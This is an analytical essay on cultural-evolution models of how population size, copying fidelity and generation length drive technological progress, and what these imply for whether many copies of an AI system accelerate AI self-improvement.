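Fidelity shouldn't be much of a bottleneck for most of what AI developers want to preserve. They can keep old weights, original texts and working programs, so a bad copy doesn't destroy the knowledge the way the deaths of older members did among the Polar Inuit. They can also try again. If a method of training a successor works only half the time but developers can tell when it has worked, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, though each attempt uses computing power.

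The need for accurate copying therefore gives little support to the second inference from the human past, that AI must build up knowledge slowly as humans did. The model of brains and culture gives little support to a sudden rise either. AI systems have been able to copy weights perfectly from the start, so that kind of fidelity has no threshold left to cross. Getting much better at passing on lessons through notes could still speed up progress, but notes already work to some extent, and nobody has shown that they would suddenly become much more useful at a particular level of accuracy.

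Copying knowledge is most likely to slow AI self-improvement where the result is hard to check. If an agent's notes on a failed experiment leave out why it failed, the next agent may repeat the experiment or abandon a good idea, even with a perfect copy of the notes.

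## Population size and the growth of human technology

Technology can improve even when people copy each other inaccurately. If enough people try to copy an expert, a few will end up better than the expert, and others can then copy them. Technology should therefore grow faster in larger populations, and it might even shrink in very small ones. This matters for the argument that human knowledge built up slowly because many people had to make changes and try them out. If progress was slow partly because there were too few people, more learners would have sped it up.

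Technological growth depends on the effective population rather than the total population. The effective population is the number of people who learn from one another. A village of 500 that regularly exchanges techniques with ten others of the same size has a larger effective population than an isolated island of 4,000.

### One expert and many learners

Henrich (2004) turned this idea into a formula in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In the model, each person in a population of *N* has some level of skill, *z*, at a task such as making nets. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

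Henrich describes the results of copying with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. Its peak is *α* below the expert's skill, so *α* is the most common shortfall. Its width depends on *β*, which measures how much the learners' results differ. The long tail raises the average skill slightly, so the average shortfall is *α* − 0.577*β*.

Population size matters because of the expert. The best of many people is likely to be further above average than the best of a few, and in this distribution the expected lead is *β* ln *N*. Average skill changes in each generation by the expert's lead minus the learners' average shortfall:

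Δ*z* = *β* ln *N* − (*α* − 0.577*β*) = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows if the population is larger than

*N*\* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

and declines if it is smaller. Suppose *α* is 7 and *β* is 1. Only about one learner in 1,100 then does better than the expert, and the critical population is about 616.

| Number of learners | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 |
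| 616 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 7.4 |
| 1 billion | 14.3 |

Each doubling of the population adds about 0.7 to the rate of improvement. This makes a large difference near the threshold, where going from 500 people to 1,000 turns a loss of 0.2 into a gain of 0.5. Going from one million to two million makes improvement only about 9% faster. A population of a billion improves about 30 times as fast as a population of 1,000, although it is a million times as large.

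Harder skills need far more learners to avoid declining. If *β* stays at 1, a skill with an *α* of 5 needs about 83 learners, and one with an *α* of 8 needs about 1,670. If the population fell from 4,000 to 1,000, the harder skill would start to decline, while the easier one would keep improving at a slower rate.

The formula also depends on people getting different results. If they all made the same mistake, *β* would be zero, and skill would fall by *α* in every generation however many people there were. This matters for anyone who wants to count copies of an AI system as a population. With 1,000 learners and an *α* of 7, doubling *β* from 1 to 2 raises the gain in skill per generation from about 0.5 to 8. Reaching the same gain with *β* still at 1 would take about 1.8 million learners.

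These values are only illustrations. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate *α* and *β* for real crafts by experiment. In the formula, skill can grow at the same speed forever, whereas in later versions learning gets harder as skill rises.

### When inventions combine

Henrich's formula describes a single skill, but technology also grows when people combine inventions. Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) studied this in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* by extending the earlier "lucky leaps" model, in which the number of major inventions levels off at a value proportional to *N*².

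Creanza and colleagues then let any two major inventions combine into a new tool. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of inventions. The number of combined tools therefore levels off at a value proportional to *N*⁴, so doubling the population multiplies that value by 16. In one simulation, a single population of 50 had about 40,000 tools, while the same number of people split into two isolated groups had about 8,000.

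These figures don't contradict Henrich's slow logarithm, because the two models predict different things. In Henrich's model, a larger population improves faster, and the improvement never stops. In the model with combinations, the number of tools eventually stops growing, at a limit that is higher for larger populations. The *N*⁴ therefore describes how many tools a population can keep, not how fast it invents them.

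It also depends on generous assumptions. In the simulations, every combination of two major inventions was useful. If each invention combined with only a handful of others, the total would grow with *N*² again. The model also assumes that larger populations lose tools less often. Creanza and colleagues warn that the relationship is very sensitive to such details, and they don't try to fit their numbers to real societies. They conclude more modestly that a small change in population, perhaps too small for archaeologists to detect, might cause a large change in technology.

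### Tools that disappeared in Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools when Europeans arrived. People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when it was joined to Australia. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich, eighteenth-century Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait used almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

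The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians had lost some of their technology. At the Rocky Cape site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappeared at around the same time. Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were disgusted at the idea of eating fish. Stone tools, however, gradually became smaller and finer.

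Henrich's model can explain this mixture. When Tasmanians lost contact with the mainland, their effective population fell below the level needed to maintain the hardest skills but stayed above the level needed for easier ones. The model assumes that all human groups are equally capable, so this explanation doesn't depend on any difference in intelligence. The model can also explain why useful tools didn't come back. Individuals might have reinvented them many times, but with too few learners, the skill of making them would have died out again.

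To estimate the effective population, Henrich started with 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. Men and women did different work, so leaving out children and one sex gives about 1,000 learners for a typical skill. Also leaving out older people, who seldom take up new practices, lowers this to about 800. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many people Tasmanians had been learning from before the sea rose, so these figures can't show how far the effective population fell.

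Tasmanians may instead have given up these tools because they no longer needed them. Some archaeologists have argued, for example, that grease protected people from the cold and damp better than clothing did. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is further from the equator and has a similar climate. People there also hunted seals and greased their skin, but they had sewn clothing, bows, barbed spears and several kinds of nets. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it harder to explain the loss of the tools by climate alone, although the two places differ in many ways besides population.

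Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end against a rough surface. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and made necklaces from pierced shells, all of which were probably harder. If that is right, Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

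The evidence about fish is uncertain too. One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich asks why, in that case, seal bones continue in later layers but fish bones don't. Researchers also disagree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues count seaworthy bark canoes among the later Tasmanians' achievements, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming.

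Vaesen and colleagues also question whether losing the best practitioners would make people give up a technology. Suppose a group's daily catch with nets falls from 100 fish to 90. The group could switch to simpler hand lines, as Henrich's account requires, but it could also practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to this critique but left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on this one case. That seems fair, but Tasmania is still weak evidence. The two sides agree only that bone tools disappeared, and this happened more than 6,000 years after the island was cut off, which leaves a lot of time for other causes.

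### Whether people copy the best

Henrich's model assumes that everyone can find and learn from the best practitioner. This is unrealistic, but it is a cautious assumption for explaining a loss of skill, because skill should decline even faster when people have worse teachers. The assumption is too generous for explaining a gain, because worse teachers should also slow improvement.

In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used a similar model to explain the Upper Palaeolithic transition, when art, ornaments, musical instruments and more elaborate tools became common, at different times in different parts of the world. In their simulation, children first learned from a parent and could then learn from a more skilled adult, choosing the most skilled adults most often. Larger populations maintained harder skills, and more migration between groups had the same effect as a larger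 population. Powell and colleagues concluded that people could have made the transition without becoming more intelligent.

*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) tested both models under other assumptions. The first test replaced Henrich's lopsided distribution with a normal distribution, in which outstanding people are much rarer. In a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 people is likely to be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. In Henrich's distribution, the figures are 5.4 and 10.8. Henrich's explanation of loss largely held with the normal distribution, because smaller populations still lost harder skills, although the population had to fall further to produce the same loss.

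Powell's explanation of gains in complexity did much worse. When children chose their second teacher at random, population size made almost no difference except in very small groups, and when they preferred to learn from typical adults, it made none. A larger population may have a better expert, but that doesn't help if people aren't especially likely to learn from that expert. Even when children preferred skilled teachers, a population of 1,000 could maintain hardly any more complexity than one of 250.

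The argument therefore depends on how people choose their teachers. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small-scale societies in which people learned mainly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues answer that these studies fit a two-stage process, in which people learn first from their parents and later from anyone clearly more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. In laboratory tasks where some options plainly work better than others, people also tend to copy success more than they copy the majority.

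In Henrich's formula, a little of this is enough. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents the rest of the time, the formula becomes

Δ*z* = *p*[−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)]

Skill changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because it implies that people lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they did lose something, a population that learned mostly from parents would have to be larger to compensate.

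Henrich and colleagues also point to later models that reach similar conclusions without the same assumptions. In one, each person either has or lacks each of many separate traits. Larger populations keep more traits even if everyone learns only from their parents, because a trait that many people have is less likely to vanish by chance. This model supports a link between population size and the number of tools a group has, but not necessarily how good each tool is.

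The effect of population size also depends on how much a skill's parts depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, represented a skill as a string of up to 50 elements and varied how many others affected the value of each one. Changing one element could then reduce the value of others, as changing a blade might stop it fitting its handle. When the elements were largely independent, populations of 500 did better than populations of ten. But when each element depended on 40 others, even populations of 10,000 did no better than populations of ten.

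Large populations lost much of their advantage for two reasons. Even when learners rarely miscopied any one element, many made at least one mistake, and in a tightly connected skill one mistake could undo most earlier improvements. The best practitioners also stood out less, so learners often chose worse ones. When Querbes and colleagues let everyone identify the single best practitioner, large populations regained most of their advantage. Henrich and colleagues object that the simulated copying errors were large enough to wipe out nearly all differences in skill, which would make choosing a good teacher useless.

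Powell's team also compared their model with the archaeological record, using genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density that Europe had at the start of its transition. They found some agreement with the dates when the new behaviour appeared. Vaesen and colleagues point to a later genetic study that suggests instead that Africa's population was shrinking during its transition and Europe's was at a historic low. Henrich and colleagues reply that a change in how much groups mix can look like a change in population size in genetic data. This is a good reason to distrust the later study, but it also limits how much support the original estimates can provide, since they rely on genetic data too.

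### Toolkits around the world

Researchers have also tested the idea by comparing the tools of living or recently recorded societies. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked at the marine foraging tools of ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts on average.

Ten groups from one region is a small sample. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 groups of farmers and herders from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. They counted the kinds of tools each group used to get or produce food, and the distinct parts of those tools. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. It was still the only significant factor when they included rainfall and temperature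 as indicators of how likely food supplies were to fail.

But an earlier study by Collard's team had found no such effect in 20 hunter-gatherer groups, whose tools varied with the risk of running out of food. Collard and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference. Food production may change what determines a group's toolkit. Hunter-gatherers may have stronger customs of sharing information, which would make up for a small population. Or population size may matter only above some threshold, since the largest hunter-gatherer group had about 12,000 people and many farming groups were much larger. A threshold around 12,000 would count against the argument about Tasmania, where the whole population was much smaller.

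In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only the study of Oceania and the one of 40 food-producing groups supported an effect of population size. Four of the others found that only environmental risk mattered. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* (Houkes, 2012) mentions an earlier objection to the population-size explanation, that some small populations have maintained very complex technologies.

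Henrich and colleagues answer that most of these studies used census populations, whereas the theory is about effective populations. If hunter-gatherers regularly learn from neighbouring groups, a group's size is a poor measure of how many people its members can learn from. Collard and colleagues had already argued against this explanation, because their study of farmers found an effect using the same kind of census figures. Their argument isn't decisive, since a census could be a reasonable guide to the effective population of settled farmers but a poor one for mobile foragers.

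The six negative results out of eight are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a study of 20 groups would miss a true correlation of 0.4 more than half the time. The positive results have other possible explanations. Larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can master harder skills because they practise them more. Better tools can also help a society feed more people, so technology may partly explain population size. The comparisons make it plausible that population size affects technology in some societies, but they don't establish the mechanism in Henrich's model.

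### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose the size of a group. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people design arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer, and members of larger groups produced better designs. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues taught people to edit images and tie knots. People who could learn from five earlier participants maintained these skills better than those who could learn from only one.

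Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) point out in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* that both experiments made the best example easy to find. In the first, participants saw a ranking by score and picked one design to look at. In the second, they saw everyone's scores and mostly copied the best performer. The experiments therefore tested the combined effect of a large group and an easy way to find its best example.

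Fay and colleagues removed the search in an experiment where 543 students made paper planes, and measured how far each plane flew. Some students worked alone and made eight planes each. The others worked in chains of eight generations, and each made one plane after looking at one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Students in the chains had to look at every plane they were shown, with the same average time for each.

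| What the students could learn from | Change in flight distance from first to eighth plane or generation |
|---|---|
| Only their own earlier planes | +1.38 m |
| One plane from the previous generation | +1.21 m |
| Two planes | +0.22 m |
| Four planes | −0.23 m |

The small changes with two and four planes were not statistically significant. Yet the larger groups seemed to have what they needed to improve. Their planes varied more, and their best plane in the first generation flew further than the best in the smaller groups. Students in every condition also tended to copy good planes more closely than bad ones.

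The students probably had too much information to take in. People can keep only about four things in mind at once, and students who had to study several planes copied all of them less accurately. Planes in the larger groups also had more folds, perhaps because students tried to combine features from different planes, and the extra folds may have made the planes harder to copy. Fay and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations.

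Paper planes are a limited test of cumulative culture. Students working alone did as well as those in chains with one model, so the task didn't require knowledge that one person would struggle to discover. The students working alone also had far more practice, since each made eight planes instead of one. The experiment shows that adding examples can hurt when people have to process all of them, but not that large populations are harmful in general.

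This helps reconcile the experiments with one another and with the models. Henrich's formula assumes that a learner among a million people finds the best of them immediately and without effort. Larger groups did better when participants could see a ranking, which came close to that assumption, but they lost their advantage when participants had to examine everything. Fay and colleagues suggest that people in real populations get around the problem by learning from one person at a time. In experiments where people developed ways of communicating in pairs and then changed partners, larger populations developed systems that were more efficient and easier to learn. Good signals could spread without anyone having to compare everyone's signals at once.

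### Why partial contact can help

More contact can also reduce the variety that larger populations depend on. In 2016 Derex and Boyd compared fully connected groups with partly connected ones. According to Creanza and colleagues, groups that developed their own solutions before sharing them found successful combinations that the fully connected groups never found. If everyone can see an early success, they may all copy it and stop exploring. People out of contact for a while can take different approaches, including some that look worse at first but prove useful in combination.

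When isolated groups meet, they can gain many new combinations of inventions. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, so two isolated groups with ten inventions each, and none in common, can try 90 pairs between them. Once they meet, they can try 190 pairs, including 100 that neither group could have tried alone. If both groups had started with the same ten inventions, meeting would add no new pairs.

In the simulations by Creanza and colleagues, a single migrant could set off a burst of new tools. When migration was rare, the burst faded because the population was too small to keep them all. More frequent migration raised the number of tools permanently. If some of the new tools increased the food supply, the population grew, which led to more migration and more tools.

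The simulations don't explain why partial contact would be better than full contact. In the simulations, one fully mixed population has more tools than the same people split into two groups, even when people often move between the groups. But the simulated people never abandon their own approach to copy someone else's early success. Real people often do. If that is why Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups missed the best combinations, the right amount of contact depends on how readily people abandon their own approaches.

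## Whether many copies of an AI act like a larger population

Once a company has trained a model, it can run many copies at once. A million copies would match the population of a large city, and all of them could do research. But in Henrich's formula, where everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, a large population helps only if its members get different results. Copies of one model all start with the same knowledge and the same gaps.

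### How much variety copies supply

Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, argue that a population's effective size depends on how unevenly influence is spread, as well as on how many people learn from one another. If a population learns from a few randomly chosen role models, its effective size is the number of role models, however many learners there are, so it is 1 if everyone learns from the same individual. By this standard, a million copies of one model have an effective population size of 1, since they all got their knowledge from the same training.

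Deffner's measure shows how well a population keeps its variety from one generation to the next, so a low number doesn't mean that improvement is slow. In Henrich's model, skill rises quickly because everyone learns from the single best person. Copies of an AI keep almost no variety, so any that appears has to come from random choices, different instructions or different tasks after they start.

Panels of AI models that vote on answers give a rough idea of how much variety this produces. If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

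*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on questions about how two sentences relate. In the main test the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. People share mistakes too, and the same formula implies that even an unlimited crowd would be worth only about six to 12.

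Votes from closely related models are less independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI systems that check product labels, the correlation was 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within a family. At 0.53, a million voters would be worth 1.9 independent ones. The correlation varies a lot between tasks, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that 16 AI judges are worth 4.7 independent votes, while *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agreed more often when both were wrong.

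Researchers, however, usually settle questions by trying things and keeping what works, rather than by voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so anyone with a reliable way to check the answers could have come close to that score.

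With such a check, shared mistakes reduce the benefit of having more copies but don't cap it. If the copies' results have a correlation of *ρ*, the differences between them are √(1 − *ρ*) times as large as they would be among independent learners. At 0.77, that is about 48%. In the earlier example using Henrich's formula, reducing *β* from 1 to 0.48 raises the critical population from 616 to about 1.2 million, so a million copies would just fail to maintain the skill. Forecasting errors are only a stand-in for differences in learning, so the exact figure means little. But the example shows that a very large group of similar learners can fail to maintain a skill that a much smaller group of varied learners could.

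### What copies can do that people can't

That calculation assumes that AI systems lose skill when they copy, as human learners do. A developer who finds a better version of an AI system can copy it exactly, whether the improvement is in the weights or in the surrounding software. If the copies' next attempts are on average neither better nor worse than the version they started from, Henrich's formula becomes

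Δ*z* = *β* ln *N*

There is then no critical population, because even one copy preserves everything, and more copies can only help. But lessons that copies pass on in notes can still lose something each time they are passed on.

Software can also pick out the best version in a way that people can't. In the paper-plane experiment, students who had to study four planes did worse than those who studied one. A program can test 10,000 versions, rank them and pass on only the winner. But the test has to be reliable. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck, and testing more versions won't change that proportion.

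Copies don't age or die either, although this isn't always an advantage. Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, simulated experiments in which pigeons learned routes home from one another. The simulated birds headed roughly towards home, stayed near their partners, remembered landmarks and avoided sharp turns. When a newcomer regularly replaced the more experienced bird in a pair, routes improved from one generation to the next. Permanent pairs with the same settings hardly improved. The newcomers had no route to remember, so they tended to drift towards home and pull their partners with them.

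The final difference was much smaller. With the settings that gave the best final routes, the straight-line distance was 88.4% of the distance flown for pairs with newcomers and 87.5% for permanent pairs. AI developers can also get the benefit of newcomers while keeping the experienced copy, by starting a fresh one that hasn't seen the earlier attempts.

### One large model or many small ones

Rohin Shah has questioned whether AI needs a population at all. Splitting up learning among many brains saves resources if the resources a brain needs rise with the square of what it learns, but not if they rise in proportion, as Shah expects for AI.

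Even for brains, sharing knowledge takes resources, which reduces the saving from dividing up discovery. If the resources a brain needs grow with the square of the knowledge it holds, ten units of knowledge require 100 units of resources in one brain and 10 in total across ten brains that discover one unit each. If learning from the others takes up one extra unit in each brain, each requires 4 and the total is 40. If it takes up two, the total is 90 and the saving has almost disappeared. The saving is much larger when there is more to discover. For 100 units of knowledge, the totals are 10,000 for one brain and 900 for a hundred brains that each discover one unit and use two more to learn from the others.

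If an AI model's cost rises only in proportion to how much it discovers, splitting the discoveries among several models saves nothing, and a single model also avoids the cost of sharing them. Shah argues that a shortage of computing power does not favour sharing either, because it makes every new discovery more expensive by the same factor for one large model as for many small ones. This assumes that the large model fits on the available hardware. If the largest practical model can discover only six units, discovering ten requires at least two models.

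The cost may not rise in proportion either. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers make the best use of computing power by increasing a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. Training cost is roughly proportional to size multiplied by the amount of text, so doubling both roughly quadruples the cost. If knowledge grows in line with size, this relationship is closer to Shah's description of brains than to his description of AI. But nobody has a good measure of how much a model can discover, and one large model may be able to do things that no number of small ones could.

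The comparison also leaves out time. A model that tries ten ideas one after another takes ten times as long as ten models that each try one. To try all ten at once, a developer would run ten copies of the large model, which would again be a population. Shah's argument is therefore stronger against splitting knowledge between many small models than against running many copies of a large one.

### The case for a social route

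Other researchers think that intelligence grows mainly through interaction. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue that AI's main difficulty is shifting from learning from existing data to producing new data. A model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. An agent that learns by acting can produce its own data, but in a small, unchanging world it soon repeats the same actions and stops learning.

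Other agents keep changing the environment an agent learns in. A beginner that plays against copies of itself faces an opponent of its own strength that improves along with it, whereas if it played only against a grandmaster, it would never win and so never find out what works. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope that richer forms of competition, cooperation and division of labour would let each innovation create openings for the next, as in human culture, but they acknowledge that existing systems don't achieve this. In two-player contests, for example, skilled agents end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a cycle.

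In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply a similar idea to AI takeoff. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. They expect the next leap to come from people and AI agents working together in large numbers. An agent could start copies of itself, give them different parts of a hard problem and combine the results.

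Part of their evidence is that some models trained to reason produce something like a debate between different points of view, and that encouraging this makes them more accurate. This supports the idea that disagreement is useful, but it also supports Shah, because a single model produced the whole debate. New data doesn't have to come from other agents either. An AI system that runs experiments on other models gets results that weren't in any model's training data.

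### When teams of agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models and giving teams and single agents equal computing budgets. They organised the teams in four ways. Agents either had a coordinator that assigned and checked their work, debated with each other, had both a coordinator and debate, or worked alone and had their answers joined together at the end.

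| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The average across all teams and tasks was a loss of 0.3%. Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. But making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that have to happen in order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. Teams assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the materials, and used up their budget on messages.

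Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, teams will help less on any given task as models improve, though developers may then give the models harder tasks.

These results show how best to divide a fixed budget, but they provide little evidence about what a million extra copies would add. The teams were small, and the agents that worked alone had nobody to pick out the best answer. In Henrich's model, being able to pick out the best is the main advantage of numbers. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, notes that several earlier studies did vary the number of agents and found that gains can level off or reverse as a team grows.

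Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested whether a lack of variety explains this. They had groups of two to 16 agents vote or debate on seven sets of questions. Groups of identical agents stopped improving beyond about four agents. Sixteen identical agents that voted got 65.3% right, while two agents with different models and different assigned personalities got 67.7%. With different personalities but the same model, it took eight agents to match the 16 identical ones. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters. The 65.3% is an average over three of them, so part of the mixed pair's advantage may have come from including a better model.

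### Whether their ideas differ

Research depends more on new ideas than on answers to set questions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) scored product ideas by how much they differed from one another. When people chose the problem and AI proposed the solution, the ideas scored 0.739. Ideas from an AI agent that revised them twice to make them bolder scored 0.575, probably because the agent kept revising in the same direction. People working without AI had the most varied ideas.

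*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that adding agents, giving them more varied personalities and letting them talk for longer all made research ideas more diverse. But the benefit of adding agents may run out quickly. The review *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a simulated scientific community that worked best with eight members and scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single agent.

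It's also unclear how much diversity improves the research itself. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports that Audran-Reiss and colleagues found in 2025 that agents with more diverse ideas did better on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. But *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six research agents on 18 tasks, found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final score. Agents that quickly focused on a promising direction did better. In the same study, always building on the best solution so far worked well when improvements were easy to find, while a broader search worked better when they were rare. If that pattern holds more widely, variety should matter most for the rare discoveries that could cause a jump.

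### Whether agents build on earlier work

Most experiments with groups of agents meet only some of the four conditions for cumulative culture.

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents no memory between turns except messages and a shared store of text that gradually decayed. The agents divided up the work, developed rules for maintaining the store and wrote increasingly complex stories and myths. This is accumulation, but there is no evidence that the later texts were better at anything. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated world, found that long lines of descent among the agents' creations appeared only when agents could reuse and extend earlier ones. When agents could pass on ideas only in messages, the lines stayed short, however much the agents produced.

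In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages to complete a task, and new agents learned some languages that they couldn't have built alone. This comes close to meeting the strictest part of the definition of cumulative culture, but other agents could build the same languages unaided.

Selection doesn't guarantee that a population of AI agents will improve. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving to others. The better half survived each round, and new agents got advice from the survivors. Over ten generations under the same rules, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

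The clearest example of useful changes accumulating comes from a system that hardly resembles a population. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had an AI agent repeatedly rewrite the software of a research agent. They tested each new version on hidden data and kept it only if it beat the best so far. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, each building on the last. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a version that people had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-developed version on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used for selection.

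This meets all four conditions, but the gains have limits. The underlying language models never changed, and two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. When one of the improved agents took over the rewriting, Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell whether it did better than the human-built agent. The experiment shows that improvements built on one another, but not that they made the next improvement easier to find.

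### Shorter generations

Henrich's formula gives the gain per generation, but AI and human generations have very different lengths. Dividing the gain by *T*, the length of a generation, gives the pace of improvement:

*β* ln(*N*/*N*\*) / *T*

Here *N*\* is the critical population, and the top line is the earlier gain written more compactly. Halving *T* doubles the pace. The figures below use the earlier example, with *α* = 7 and *β* = 1.

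| Number of learners | Length of a generation | Gain in skill per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 years | 0.37 |
| 1 million | 1 year | 7.4 |
| 2 million | 1 year | 8.1 |
| 1 million | 6 months | 14.8 |
| 1.6 billion | 1 year | 14.8 |

A developer with a million copies would need 1,600 times as many to match the gain from halving the time between model generations. Doubling the population helps more than halving that time only if the population is less than twice the critical size. Below the critical size, skill declines, and shorter generations make it decline faster.

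The rewriting experiment shows why generations matter. If the system had made all 99 rewrites of the original agent at once, it could have kept only the best one, unless it found a way to combine several. Because it worked in sequence, it kept an improvement about every 27 hours on average and could build on it immediately.

However, the formula may fail for AI because it holds the gain per generation fixed. People who had half as long to learn a craft would probably learn less of it, and a developer who trains a model for half as long on the same chips uses half as much computation. If the improvement also shrinks by half, shorter generations don't speed up progress. They help most when much of the time between models is spent waiting, for example for people to review results.

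The length of a generation also depends on the kind of knowledge. Copies can share a discovery on the day they make it, so notes and software may go through hundreds of generations before developers train new weights. Improvement can be as fast as these short generations allow if most of it can go into software, but it is limited by the time between training runs if important changes require new weights.

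Copies can also do different jobs, whereas the formula counts only the best performer at a single skill. A million copies might run a million different experiments, each contributing something. Extra copies would then add more than the logarithm implies, until they ran out of useful experiments or of chips to run them on.

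## Why innovation slows as knowledge accumulates

Extra copies and shorter generations help only if each generation can still learn what the last one knew. Henrich's formula assumes that learners fall short of the expert by the same average amount however skilled the expert is. But a physicist has more to learn than a maker of stone tools. If learning takes up more and more of each life, people have less time left to invent, and progress may slow or stop.

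### A ceiling on skill

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, changed Henrich's formula so that the loss in each generation grows with the skill people have already accumulated:

Δ*z* = −*αz* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *z* is the average skill of the previous generation, and *α* is now the loss per unit of skill. The gain from having many learners stays the same while the loss grows, so skill stops rising when the two are equal:

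*z*ₘₐₓ = *β*(0.577 + ln *N*) / *α*

If *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 1, the ceiling is about 75 for a population of a thousand and 144 for a million. Halving the loss per unit of skill doubles both figures. The population of a thousand would have to grow to about 1.8 million to double its ceiling by growth alone. With the original values, a population of any size closes a tenth of the remaining gap to its ceiling each generation. Starting from zero skill, it gets halfway there in about seven generations and 90% of the way in 22.

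The ceiling exists only because the loss keeps growing. If the loss levelled off at 7, as in the earlier example with Henrich's formula, a thousand people would keep improving forever.

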